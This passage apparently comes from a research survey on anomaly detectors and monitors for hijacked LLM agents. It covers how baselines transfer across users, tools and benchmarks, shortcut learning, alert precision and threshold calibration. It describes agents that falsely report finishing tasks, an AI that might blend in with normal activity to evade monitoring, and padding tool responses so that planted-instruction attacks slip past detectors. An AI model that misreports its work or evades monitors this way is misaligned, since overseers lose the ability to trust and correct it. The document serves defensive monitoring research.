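These opinions conflict less than they first appear to, because the engineer was describing which method had been useful day to day, while the researcher was talking about threats for which nobody could yet have written a signature. Neither anomaly detection's poor record against ordinary intrusions nor the lack of alternatives establishes whether it would catch a new kind of attack. The researcher himself warned that a sufficiently advanced AI system could blend in with normal activity. None of the three specialists could point to a confirmed case of a fully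 autonomous AI attack, so their advice is based on judgement rather than tests.

All three thought the most reliable warning sign was output out of proportion to the task. One gave the example of an AI that disguises an entire codebase where a human attacker would disguise a single function. A baseline of past behaviour might flag the unusual volume of work, but to tell whether it was excessive, a monitor would also need to know what the job required.

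## Whether normal behaviour carries over to new users, tasks and tools

A baseline can stop fitting an agent's normal work for several reasons. If a deployment handles a set of tasks, the probability of a run r is

P(r) = Σ P(task) × P(r | task)

summed over those tasks. When the mix of tasks changes, only P(task) changes. An accountant might start asking for tax exports every day instead of once a year, while the agent does each export as before. When an operator gives the agent a new language model that checks its work twice, P(r | task) changes although the requests stay the same. New tools are harder on a baseline because its past runs contain no examples of them, which is why the bigram model flagged the person booking a room. A new user can bring all of these changes at once.

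Most experiments with new users, tasks or tools used supervised detectors, so they test whether the difference between good and bad runs carries over, and only indirectly whether normal behaviour does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Four of those detectors fit their models to normal runs only: TraceAegis, Praetor, *Trajectory Guard* and Skynet. Praetor's evaluation was the only one of the four to measure how such a change affects normal runs. Replacing a fifth of the tools made about a quarter of normal tasks fail.

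The supervised studies held out different things. Zavrak held out tasks. Abbasi and colleagues held out invented users, tasks, tools and finally a whole benchmark. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) held out tasks, language models and business domains, and *OpenClawBench* held out one language model.

### Recognising the task instead of the attack

Zavrak split the RAS-Eval runs, which come from 80 tasks, in two ways. A random split puts runs of the same task in both the training set and the test set. A task-disjoint split keeps all of a task's runs in one set, so every task in the test set is new to the detector. The detector was a neural network trained on labelled attacks. One version used only metadata: each tool's name, a number calculated from its arguments, and the length of its response. Another used the content of the arguments and responses, encoded as vectors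 that are close together when the texts have similar meanings.

| What the detector reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector can do well on a random split by learning which tasks attackers targeted most. In an invented example, a task using an alarm tool has 60 attacked runs and 2 normal ones, while a task using a database has 20 attacked runs and 10 normal ones. A detector that scores every alarm run above every database run has an AUROC of 0.79, although it has learned nothing about attacks. The number calculated from the arguments makes this easier because it can almost identify the task. Knowing which tasks were targeted most doesn't help the detector with a task that wasn't in the training data.

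The content detector lost less, but its score of 0.891 may overstate how well it detects attacks. All the attacked runs used one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal runs came from eight, so a detector that reads text could partly be recognising a model's style. Zavrak found that metadata didn't reveal which model was used, but he couldn't rule out that content did.

One-class detectors can memorise tasks too. If training covers the tools and arguments of certain tasks, further normal runs of those tasks will get low anomaly scores. A random split would then make the false-positive rate look low, even if the detector would flag most normal runs of a new task. Zavrak trained a metadata detector on normal runs first and then on labels, and it scored 0.510 on unseen tasks, which is about chance. He didn't test a purely one-class detector.

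### Invented users and unseen tasks

Abbasi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of new users, new tasks and new tools by testing the same set of detectors on all three. They trained the detectors on 12,536 synthetic runs from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), built with a single language model. The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The agent is hijacked in 5,536 runs and resists a planted instruction in 1,500. Another 4,000 runs are routine, and the remaining 1,500 are hard negatives, harmless runs whose content looks like an attack. Each run belongs to an invented user with a name, an employer and a list of contacts.

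The researchers trained five types of detector, all on labelled attacks:

- The behaviour model uses ten features that don't name any tool, such as the length of the run and of the tools' responses.
- The combined model adds how often the run calls each tool.
- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the same ten features.
- The step-text model turns each step's tool name, arguments and response into a vector, and a second network reads the vectors in order.
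- The word model uses the words and word pairs in the full text of the run.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, which needs no training.

In AgentDrift's standard split, 99.3% of the test runs belong to users who also appear in training. Abbasi and colleagues made five new splits in which no user appeared in both training and test data, and found no reliable fall in AUROC for any detector in any of them. On unseen tasks, the combined model's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence model's fell by 0.020, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

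This is weaker evidence about new users than it sounds, because the same language model wrote every run. The invented users have different names, employers and contacts, but a new user brings no new habits. A user's identity can also help predict whether a run is normal. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) report in *DriftNet* that looking up the user is enough to classify 86% of AgentDrift's runs correctly, whereas calling every run normal would be right 56% of the time. Their own supervised detector, whose design the step-text model copies, has an F1 of 0.983 on unseen tasks, but they acknowledge that its text vectors could carry some of the same information about the user.

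In Zavrak's metadata test, detection was much worse on unseen tasks than on familiar ones. It was only slightly worse here, probably because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools. A detector that used only tool counts did as well on unseen tasks (0.788) as on familiar ones (0.777).

### When the tools are new

Abbasi and colleagues measure how familiar a deployment's tools are by its tool coverage:

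κ = calls to tools that appear in the normal training runs / all calls

The room booking goes read, book, read. Two of the three calls use a known tool, so coverage is 0.67. To isolate the effect of new tools, the researchers kept the same test runs and hid a growing share of the tool names. In a harder test, they trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, where all the tools are new and the work is different. The last column of the table gives the range over the five domains.

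| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, all tool names hidden | AUROC, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.739–0.862 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.639–0.736 |
| Sequence, with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.747–0.870 |
| Step text | 0.998 | – | 0.904–0.959 |
| Words | 0.999 | – | 0.980–0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck (untrained) | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.829–0.925 |

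Among the detectors that don't read text, the plain sequence model is better than the behaviour and combined models when all the tools are known and worse than both when none are. The ranking changes near 50% coverage. At 48%, the combined model scores 0.825, about the same as the behaviour model, which ignores tool names. An operator who tests detectors only on familiar tools could therefore choose the worst one for a deployment where most tools are new.

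The cause is mostly that the sequence model never sees an unknown tool in training. It represents each known tool by 32 learned numbers and any unknown tool by another 32. Training never fits this last set to data, and a routine penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. In a new domain, every call uses these untrained numbers. On average, the tool input alone raised the scores of normal runs by 6.5 compared with normal runs in training. The scores are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of an attack, so this is like multiplying the odds by about 680.

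The combined model goes wrong more simply. Its score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (behaviour weight × feature) + Σ (tool weight × count) + constant

When every tool is new, all the tool counts are zero, so the tool term is the same for every run and can't help rank them. The ranking then depends only on the behaviour term. Training fitted that term's weights to work alongside the tool counts, so on their own they rank runs worse than the behaviour model's weights do.

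Dropout partly fixes this. During training, the researchers replaced each tool name with "unknown" with a probability of 0.2, so the sequence model had to learn to work without some of the names. This didn't reduce performance when all the tools were known, and it raised AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794 when all names were hidden, still below the behaviour model's 0.830. The sequence model with dropout also scored below the behaviour model in each of the five new domains. A similar change to the combined model made it rank runs in new domains almost exactly as the behaviour model did.

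A one-class detector could also use dropout, since dropout needs no attack labels. The detector would then treat an occasional unknown tool as normal, which would help the person booking a room, but it might also miss an attack that depends on one.

The detectors that read text held up much better. A general text encoder can place a new tool's name and arguments near similar text, so the detector has no untrained inputs. AlignmentCheck also depends on what tool names mean, and its score fell by 0.091 when the researchers hid them. AgentDrift is an extreme case, though, because its domains share no tools. Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on AgentDojo, leaving out one suite at a time, and the combined model did not consistently do worse than the behaviour model.

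### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the detectors on AgentDojo without retraining them. They used 392 normal runs and 2,294 successfully attacked runs, recorded from five language models. Only 7.5% of the calls in these runs went to tools known from AgentDrift. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on held-out tasks.

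| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step text | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, even though the last column shows that AgentDojo's attacks can be detected from these features. The behaviour model's failure is less informative than the others, because its features are fairly weak on AgentDojo even when the model is trained there.

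On the same runs, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was trained on neither benchmark and has no baseline to carry over, so these scores support checking actions against the request but are not evidence for shared baselines. The scores may be inflated, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and could have refined it with those attacks in mind. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck did slightly worse than the combined model.

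### Shortcuts in the data

A detector can learn a feature that separates good runs from bad ones in one collection but has little to do with the behaviour it is meant to detect. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the word model shows how easily it can happen on both benchmarks. In AgentDrift, each category of run came from its own template. The text "2026" appears in 74% of the routine training runs, 5% of the attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the successfully attacked runs and in no normal run, so a rule that only searches for those phrases separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 95% of the runs where the attack failed, so the rule detects attempts to hijack the agent whether or not they succeed.

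Detectors that don't read text can also learn shortcuts. The behaviour model relies most on the length of the tools' responses. Attacked runs have shorter responses in AgentDrift but slightly longer ones in AgentDojo. In AgentDrift, the responses are shorter even in steps unrelated to the attack, which suggests a quirk of how the language model wrote them.

Response length is also an unreliable signal because attackers can change it. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each response containing a planted instruction, the share of attacks caught fell from 77% to 3% for the combined model, from 68% to 0% for the sequence model, and from 80% to 53% for the step-text model. They didn't check whether agents would still follow the planted instructions in the longer responses.

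Training only on normal runs wouldn't necessarily avoid shortcuts. A one-class detector trained on AgentDrift's routine runs could learn that they usually contain "2026" and give higher anomaly scores to runs that don't. Such a detector would appear to catch most attacks but would also tend to flag the harmless hard negatives.

Shortcuts are a plausible reason for the failure on AgentDojo, but the experiment can't confirm this because the two benchmarks have different tools, tasks, agents, attacks and definitions of a successful attack. New tools alone can't explain the failure, since the step-text and word models stayed above 0.90 in new AgentDrift domains but fell to chance on AgentDojo. The mix of agents doesn't explain it either. One version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the attacked runs, but correcting for this left the combined model at 0.486.

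The result depends on which runs are counted as negatives. When Abbasi and colleagues included AgentDojo's 4,987 failed attacks alongside the normal runs, the combined model's AUROC rose from 0.473 to 0.626, because the model gave failed attacks lower scores than normal runs. To find out why the model transferred poorly, researchers would need pairs of benchmarks that differ in only one respect. Ideally, they would also test transfer in both directions, since Abbasi and colleagues tested only from AgentDrift to AgentDojo.

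### New language models and new domains

Advani studies agents that fail without being attacked. Sometimes an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani calls this a false success, and such cases account for nearly half of the failures on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench.

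His detectors are supervised. On tau2-bench, they learned to separate false successes from real ones using the words in the agent's closing message. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, they learned to separate false claims of success from admitted failures using the sequence of calls. The table gives the results for a classifier based on decision trees.

| What is new in the test | AUROC, tau2-bench | AUROC, AppWorld |
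|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.940 | 0.972 |
| Language model | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| Tasks | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| Domain (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.665 | – |

A simpler classifier did slightly better in the new domain, at about 0.69. On tau2-bench, the detector's performance drops least with a new language model and most with a new domain. On AppWorld, a new model lowers performance more than new tasks do, so these results don't support a general rule about which change is worse. In another test, Advani trained on runs by 2024 models on an older version of the customer-service benchmark, tested on the newer version, and got an AUROC of 0.73.

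Advani attributes the loss between airline and retail to vocabulary, names and tool formats specific to one domain. Naagarajan and Streif's one-class detector gives that explanation some support, because it uses hidden states instead of words and lost little between the same two domains. The comparison is loose because their detector checked for failed runs in general, while Advani's checked for false claims of success.

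Checking the run against the request worked badly when Advani used five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the agent had completed its task. None had an AUROC above 0.65 on tau2-bench under any prompt. The models tended to judge a task complete when the agent's closing message sounded confident. Newer models might do better.

*OpenClawBench* provides a narrower test, in which only the language model is new. It contains runs by six models on the same set of tasks. The researchers removed all gpt-oss-20B runs from the training data and tested the detector on 455 of that model's runs. F1 was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included gpt-oss-20B. This drop is small compared with the differences between models included in training, for which F1 ranges from 0.633 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.810 for one of the Qwen models. But this was a single training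 run with one model held out, and the tasks and tools stayed the same.

A one-class baseline might be more sensitive to a new language model than these supervised detectors are. A supervised detector can learn to ignore habits that vary between models but are unrelated to faults, while a one-class detector has no labels to show which habits matter. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 27,803 runs by 80 models and describes agents using features that stay stable across tasks but differ between models. Those features would change when an operator replaces the agent's model, even if the users and their requests stayed the same.

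### No test on held-out real users

No published study appears to have trained a detector on some real users' agent runs and tested it on other users' runs. None of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited did so. The closest evidence comes from the Unix experiments, where profiles of one person flagged between 39% and 69% of other people's command blocks. The profiles were meant to flag other people, but the result also suggests that a baseline fitted to one user would raise many false alarms when applied to another. A baseline pooled from many users should raise fewer, though nobody has measured how many fewer.

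Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for real users. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out that the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks have only 5 to 15 handwritten user tasks per agent. Its researchers had a language model invent more tasks and rephrase them, which adds variety but doesn't show what actual customers or employees would ask for.

*ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts found that 17% of its alerts were for real attack techniques used without malicious intent, mostly by the company's own security testers. The researchers concluded that the system needed to model different types of user.

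The data for a proper test probably exist. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, some of them from *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected sessions from hundreds of people using eight coding agents. Keeping each repository's sessions together when splitting the data would come close to separating users. *TraceDance* (2026) draws on more than 250,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenClaw. Researchers could fit a baseline to normal sessions from some users and count how often it flags those from other users. They could also report tool coverage for each new user to separate unfamiliar tools from unfamiliar habits.

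It would be harder to test whether a personal baseline works better than a pooled one. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of people using the coding agent OpenHands, the vast majority of users contributed only one session, so there is no other session from the same user to compare it with.

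## Whether thresholds hold and alerts are usable when attacks are rare

A detector can have a high AUROC on a new user's runs and still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how rare attacks are.

Two classifiers with nearly the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. Meta trained both versions of PromptGuard, its classifier of attack texts, on labelled attacks. When Chennabasappa and colleagues tested them on English texts, the first had an AUROC of 0.987 and the second 0.98. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. AUROC averages the share of attacks caught over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, but an operator would use only the first few per cent of that range.

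### Precision at a 2% attack rate

Precision depends on the attack prevalence π, the share of attacked runs that the detector catches (its recall) and the false-positive rate:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Abbasi and colleagues applied this formula to the detectors they had trained on labelled AgentDrift runs. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training runs. On test runs with familiar tools, the combined model, which uses tool counts and general behaviour, had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision is

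0.02 × 0.771 / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076

If 20 of 1,000 runs were attacked, the detector, which has an AUROC of 0.879, would raise about 203 alerts. About 15 would be correct, which is about 12 false alerts for every true one.

The same formula is easier to reason about as odds:

odds that an alert is correct = (recall / false-positive rate) × (π / (1 − π))

Before any alert, the odds that a run is attacked are 1 to 49. An alert from the combined model multiplies those odds by about 4 (the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, 0.771/0.192), which raises them to roughly 1 to 12. For half the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate could be no higher than 1.6% (0.771/49).

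| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | at least 0.77 | 15 |

The word model is the only one here that an analyst could comfortably use, but its score is high because of templates in the synthetic data.

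Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, so at most 2% of alarms would be correct. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 and the detector caught 70% of intrusions, 58% would be correct. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Based on research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants, he thought most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, although he found only one suitable study of them.

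His target of 1 in 100,000 doesn't apply directly to agents, because a run combines many events, so the share of runs attacked will be higher than the share of single events. Nobody knows what that share of runs is. Abbasi and colleagues used shares of 1% to 10%, and the size of their test set determined the lower limit. If 0.1% of runs were attacked, the combined model's precision would be 0.004, or one correct alert in 250. As agents get better at resisting planted instructions, successful hijacks become rarer, and the precision of an unchanged detector falls.

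A stricter threshold would remove some false alerts but also miss more attacks. Abbasi and colleagues summarised this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall, at 2% prevalence. The combined model averaged 0.232 and the sequence model 0.382, while random scores averaged 0.022. Stricter thresholds would therefore help, but an operator who wants to catch most attacks would still have to read many false alerts.

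The same precision formula applies to one-class detectors, but none of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited varied the share of attacked runs. The published rates imply a precision of about 0.37 at the clinic and 0.21 in purchasing for TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, and 0.67 for Skynet. However, Skynet's false-positive rate comes from 5 flagged runs out of 562, so its precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.86. Its normal and abnormal runs also came from different benchmarks. All these estimates assume that attackers don't adapt, and features an attacker can influence are weak evidence that a run is safe.

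### Harmless runs that look like attacks

The false-positive rate of 0.192 is itself an average over two kinds of harmless run. The combined model flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's routine runs and 38.7% of its hard negatives, which resemble attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test runs, so the overall rate is

0.73 × 0.118 + 0.27 × 0.387 = 0.19

At 2% prevalence, precision would be 0.117 if every harmless run were routine and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative, a threefold difference with the same detector, threshold and attack rate. This matters when an operator moves a detector from a department that does routine work to one, such as a security team, that handles suspicious-looking material every day.

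The choice of negatives would probably matter at least as much for a one-class detector, which would instead have most trouble with rare but legitimate work, such as the accountant's yearly tax export. A test set of common tasks contains few such runs, so it would make the detector look more precise than it is.

Alerts on failed attacks are harder to classify as true or false. The combined model flagged 21.8% of the runs in which the agent resisted a planted instruction, and Abbasi and colleagues left these runs out of the precision figures. Such alerts would be false positives to an operator who only wants to know about hijacked agents, but might be useful to one who wants to know where attackers are planting instructions.

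### AlignmentCheck's alerts

AlignmentCheck uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, and flags a run if any step fails that check. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision of this rule with two different language models.

| Judge | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
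| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, the two judges have nearly identical AUROCs, but one judge's alerts are more than three times as precise as the other's. An operator who compared only AUROCs would miss this difference. The better judge on AgentDojo is the worse one on AgentDrift, possibly because AgentDrift's harmless runs include hard negatives.

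The figure of 0.320 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because AgentDojo supplied only 392 normal runs and the judge flagged about 15 of them. Some of those flags arose only because the released software flags a step by default when the judge refuses to answer. Leaving out the refusals lowers the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

Meta's own test of AlignmentCheck, with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, implies a precision of about 0.40 at 2% prevalence, so even the most favourable of these results would mean more false alerts than true ones. That might be acceptable if the user only has to confirm an action after each alert, but it would create a lot of work if each alert starts an investigation.

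### Thresholds in a new domain

All the precision figures for trained detectors so far come from runs with familiar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain from training, such as email or coding, the combined model's false-positive rate rose to between 0.503 and 0.722, compared with 0.121 to 0.321 for models trained on the same domains. At 2% prevalence, a false-positive rate of 0.503 limits precision to 0.04 even if the detector catches every attack.

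Much of this comes from the combined model's tool term, which is the same for every run when all the tools are new. The term happens to be high, between 1.65 and 1.90 on the logit scale, so it multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by 5 to 7 and pushes many normal runs over the old threshold.

Dropout, which hides some tool names during training, corrects most of this for the sequence model. When all tool names were hidden, the plain version's false-positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737, while the dropout version's stayed between 0.053 and 0.070. Dropout therefore helped the threshold more than the ranking, which still got clearly worse.

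A threshold can fail in a new domain even when the detector has no untrained inputs. The step-text model has none, and it still ranked runs well in new domains. But its scores for normal runs rose by 5.2 to 7.4 logits in the medical, coding and web domains, as much as the sequence model's did. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.046 in the medical domain, 0.049 in coding and 0.106 in web browsing. At a rate of 0.106, precision can't exceed 0.16 if 2% of runs are attacks. In banking and email, the threshold missed more attacks, and recall fell from about 0.80 to 0.345 and 0.620 respectively. An operator can't tell beforehand whether an old threshold will raise more false alarms or miss more attacks.

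The number of alerts may not reveal the problem either. On AgentDojo, the combined model at its old threshold flagged 22.4% of normal runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The rate on normal runs is close to the 19.2% seen on AgentDrift, so it looks unremarkable, but an alert no longer helps distinguish hijacked runs from normal ones.

### Resetting the threshold on local runs

An operator can try to correct a threshold without knowing which local runs were attacked. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain and chose the threshold that reproduced the detector's original alert rate. This reduced the combined model's average false-positive rate to between 0.217 and 0.312, depending on the domain. The ranking of runs stayed the same because only the threshold changed.

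Suppose a deployment has 1,000 runs, 20 of them attacked, and the operator has time for 60 alerts. Setting the threshold just below the 60th-highest score produces 60 alerts, but the number of attacked runs among them depends on the ranking. A perfect ranking would include all 20, while a random one would include 1.2 on average. The alert budget can also limit recall. If the operator can review only 1% of runs and 2% are attacked, even a perfect detector will miss half the attacks. In a further analysis at 2% prevalence, the reset sequence model caught 12% to 27% of attacks.

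Resetting the threshold gives firmer control over false alarms when the operator has local runs known to be normal, because the conformal rule then applies. *ConfGuard* (2026) calibrated a monitor for language-model agents that help with machine maintenance, using 50 machine histories of the kind expected in deployment. The aim was to escalate at most 5% of normal time windows. The monitor escalated between 2.1% and 3.4% of them on average, even when machines wore out up to 30% faster or slower than the system had been trained to predict. So a threshold can keep false alarms under control even when the underlying predictions are somewhat wrong. The calibration data must still match deployment conditions, and calibrating on separate windows instead of whole histories did not meet the 5% target.

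New tasks often have no calibration runs of their own. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a robotics paper, sets thresholds on successful runs of familiar tasks and then monitors unfamiliar ones. It acknowledges that the false-alarm guarantee then holds only approximately and describes the practice as standard. Results on AgentDrift's held-out domains suggest that the approximation can be very poor for agents.

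Limiting false alarms can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a monitor trained on runs with known outcomes to estimate the risk that an unfinished agent run will fail. With thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, 25 of the 48 trained versions raised no alert on any test run. Their scores took only a few distinct values, and so many successful runs received the highest score that flagging it would have exceeded the limit. One version worked well on customer-service tasks, catching 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard as evidence that a monitor can rank runs well by risk without producing useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

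### False alarms that fall on a few users

A threshold can meet its target on average and still fail some users badly. Suppose 100 people use an agent equally often. The detector wrongly flags 0.5% of normal runs for 90 of them and 5.5% for the other 10:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

The operator sees a false-positive rate of 1%, as intended. If each person makes 1,000 normal runs a year, the 90 users get 5 false alerts each and the other 10 get 55 each. Those 10 people receive more than half of all the false alerts. They are probably the ones with unusual jobs, like the person booking rooms. An analyst may learn to dismiss their alerts, including any that are real.

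Differences between real computer users can be much larger than this. Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues recorded the network traffic of 350 employees of one company for about five weeks (*Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection*, 2009). Their detector, which needs no examples of attacks, counts events such as new connections in each 15-minute period and raises an alert when the count passes a threshold. To give every employee a 1% false-positive rate on one common type of connection, the threshold would have to be about 50 for some people and 7,000 for others. A shared threshold of, say, 1,000 would flag the heaviest users repeatedly, while an intruder on one of the quietest machines could open hundreds of extra connections unnoticed.

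Separate thresholds make false alarms more even across machines, but they don't protect every machine equally. An intruder can hide far more traffic on a machine with a threshold of 7,000 than on one with a threshold of 50. Barman and colleagues also found that separate thresholds bring little benefit to an operator who cares only about false alarms. The benefit comes mainly from catching attacks that a shared threshold would miss.

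This seems to conflict with the Unix experiments of Schonlau and colleagues, where a shared threshold tended to work better. But their scores were already comparable across users, unlike raw connection counts. An operator should therefore check whether normal scores differ between users before setting separate thresholds.

Anomaly detection in particle physics has the same problem, and researchers there can measure it precisely. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives each event a p-value, roughly the share of calibration events with scores at least as high. For normal events, p-values should average 0.5. With one calibration set for all the data, the average was 0.66 in the lowest of six energy-related bins and 0.33 in the highest, where normal events looked too anomalous. Calibrating each bin separately brought the average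 to 0.5 in all six.

### A threshold for each group

In Mondrian calibration, the operator divides runs into groups, for example by user, job or set of tools, and applies the conformal rule separately to each group's normal runs. The false-positive guarantee then holds within each group instead of only on average, provided the group's new runs resemble its calibration runs.

Separate thresholds for each group require more data. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) shows that each group must meet the minimum number of calibration runs on its own. With a 1% target, the minimum is 99 normal runs per group, so separate thresholds for 100 users need at least 9,900 runs, while one shared threshold needs 99. Five groups based on people's jobs would need 495. If a group has fewer runs than the minimum, the method sets that group's threshold as high as possible, and the detector never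 raises an alert for the group. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a guarantee that holds for nearly every calibration set, and not just on average, typically needs more runs and a more conservative threshold.

Barman and colleagues' early results suggest that a few groups can give most of the benefit of individual thresholds. Using only a few would also suit the administrators they consulted, several of whom preferred identical settings because they are easier to check and make alarms easier to interpret. If some groups are still too small, the operator can merge similar ones. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) proposes this for classifiers with missing inputs and notes that the guarantee then covers the merged group, not each group in it. A small team with unusual work could therefore again receive most of the false alarms.

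Another option is to move each group's threshold towards the shared one:

threshold = w × group threshold + (1 − w) × shared threshold

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses this method for survey groups of 32 to 355 people, because thresholds based on the smallest groups were unstable. The weight w is close to 1 for large groups and close to 0 for small ones. For example, w could be n/(n + 100), where n is the number of calibration runs in the group. Suppose the shared threshold is 2 nats and the runs of the staff who book rooms give a threshold of 4. With 25 of their runs, w is 0.2 and the threshold is 2.4, so the room booking, which scored 3.23, still raises a false alarm. With 400 runs, w is 0.8 and the threshold is 3.6, so the booking no longer raises an alarm.

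## How much local data a baseline needs

An operator can blend baselines as well as thresholds. A new deployment starts with a model fitted to other deployments' runs, and its own runs gradually get more weight. How quickly that weight should increase depends mainly on how closely its work resembles the other deployments' work.

### Whose runs to count together

The operator first has to decide whose runs share a baseline. The unit could be an agent, a principal, everyone in the same role, or a family of similar tasks. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends a baseline for each agent, on the grounds that generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed detections. It also recommends measuring different things for different agents, such as outbound email for a customer-support agent and commands run for a coding agent. The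 guidance cites no experiments.

A baseline for a single user is more specific than one for a whole deployment, but it takes longer to collect. Suppose 100 people each give an assistant one task every working day. The deployment collects the 99 normal runs needed for a 1% threshold on its first day, while a single user needs about 20 weeks. But the first day's runs are a poor sample of the year's work because they leave out occasional tasks, such as closing the monthly accounts or requesting a tax export. An operator should therefore check which kinds of task the runs cover, as well as how many runs there are.

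Grouping people by role is a compromise, and a model can work out the groups for itself. Perusquía, Griffin and Villa (2020), in *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems*, describe one that Turcotte and colleagues used for computer logins. Each user u has several hidden scores θ, each machine i has matching scores β, and

expected logins = Σ θᵤⱼ × βᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the hidden features j. One feature might correspond to working in finance and another to engineering. If a payroll server scores 5 on finance and 0.1 on engineering, an accountant with scores of 2 and 0 should log in about 10 times, and an engineer with scores of 0 and 2 about 0.2 times. Ten logins would be routine for the accountant and very surprising for the engineer. With tools in place of machines, the same model could compare a new user of an agent with their peers, although it would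 need some activity from that user to tell who their peers are.

An operator can also generate runs before launch. *Agent-Sentry* used a language model to invent 757 tasks. These tasks and their rewordings produced 3,299 normal runs across seven agents, several hundred per agent. The frequencies in such runs could be badly wrong, so it is probably best to treat them as pooled data that real runs will replace.

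Some developers use little local data. *Behavioral AI*, a software package, learns an agent's normal behaviour from 50 completed turns by default. If each turn counts as a run, the lowest false-positive rate that 50 turns can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%, even if the operator uses none of them for training. Optimizely's *Beyond evals* describes a more cautious system that starts in a learning mode and intervenes only later.

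### Blending pooled and local counts

For a bigram model, the blended probability of a step is

P = (local count + m × pooled probability) / (local total + m)

The local count is how many times this step followed the previous symbol in the new deployment, and the local total is how many steps of any kind followed that symbol. The operator chooses m.

Suppose that "book" makes up 1% of the steps after "read" in the pooled runs. On the first day there are no local counts, so P is 0.01 and a booking has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Later, the deployment has 20 steps after "read", of which 8 are bookings. With m = 20,

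P = (8 + 20 × 0.01) / (20 + 20) = 0.205

and the surprisal falls to 1.6 nats.

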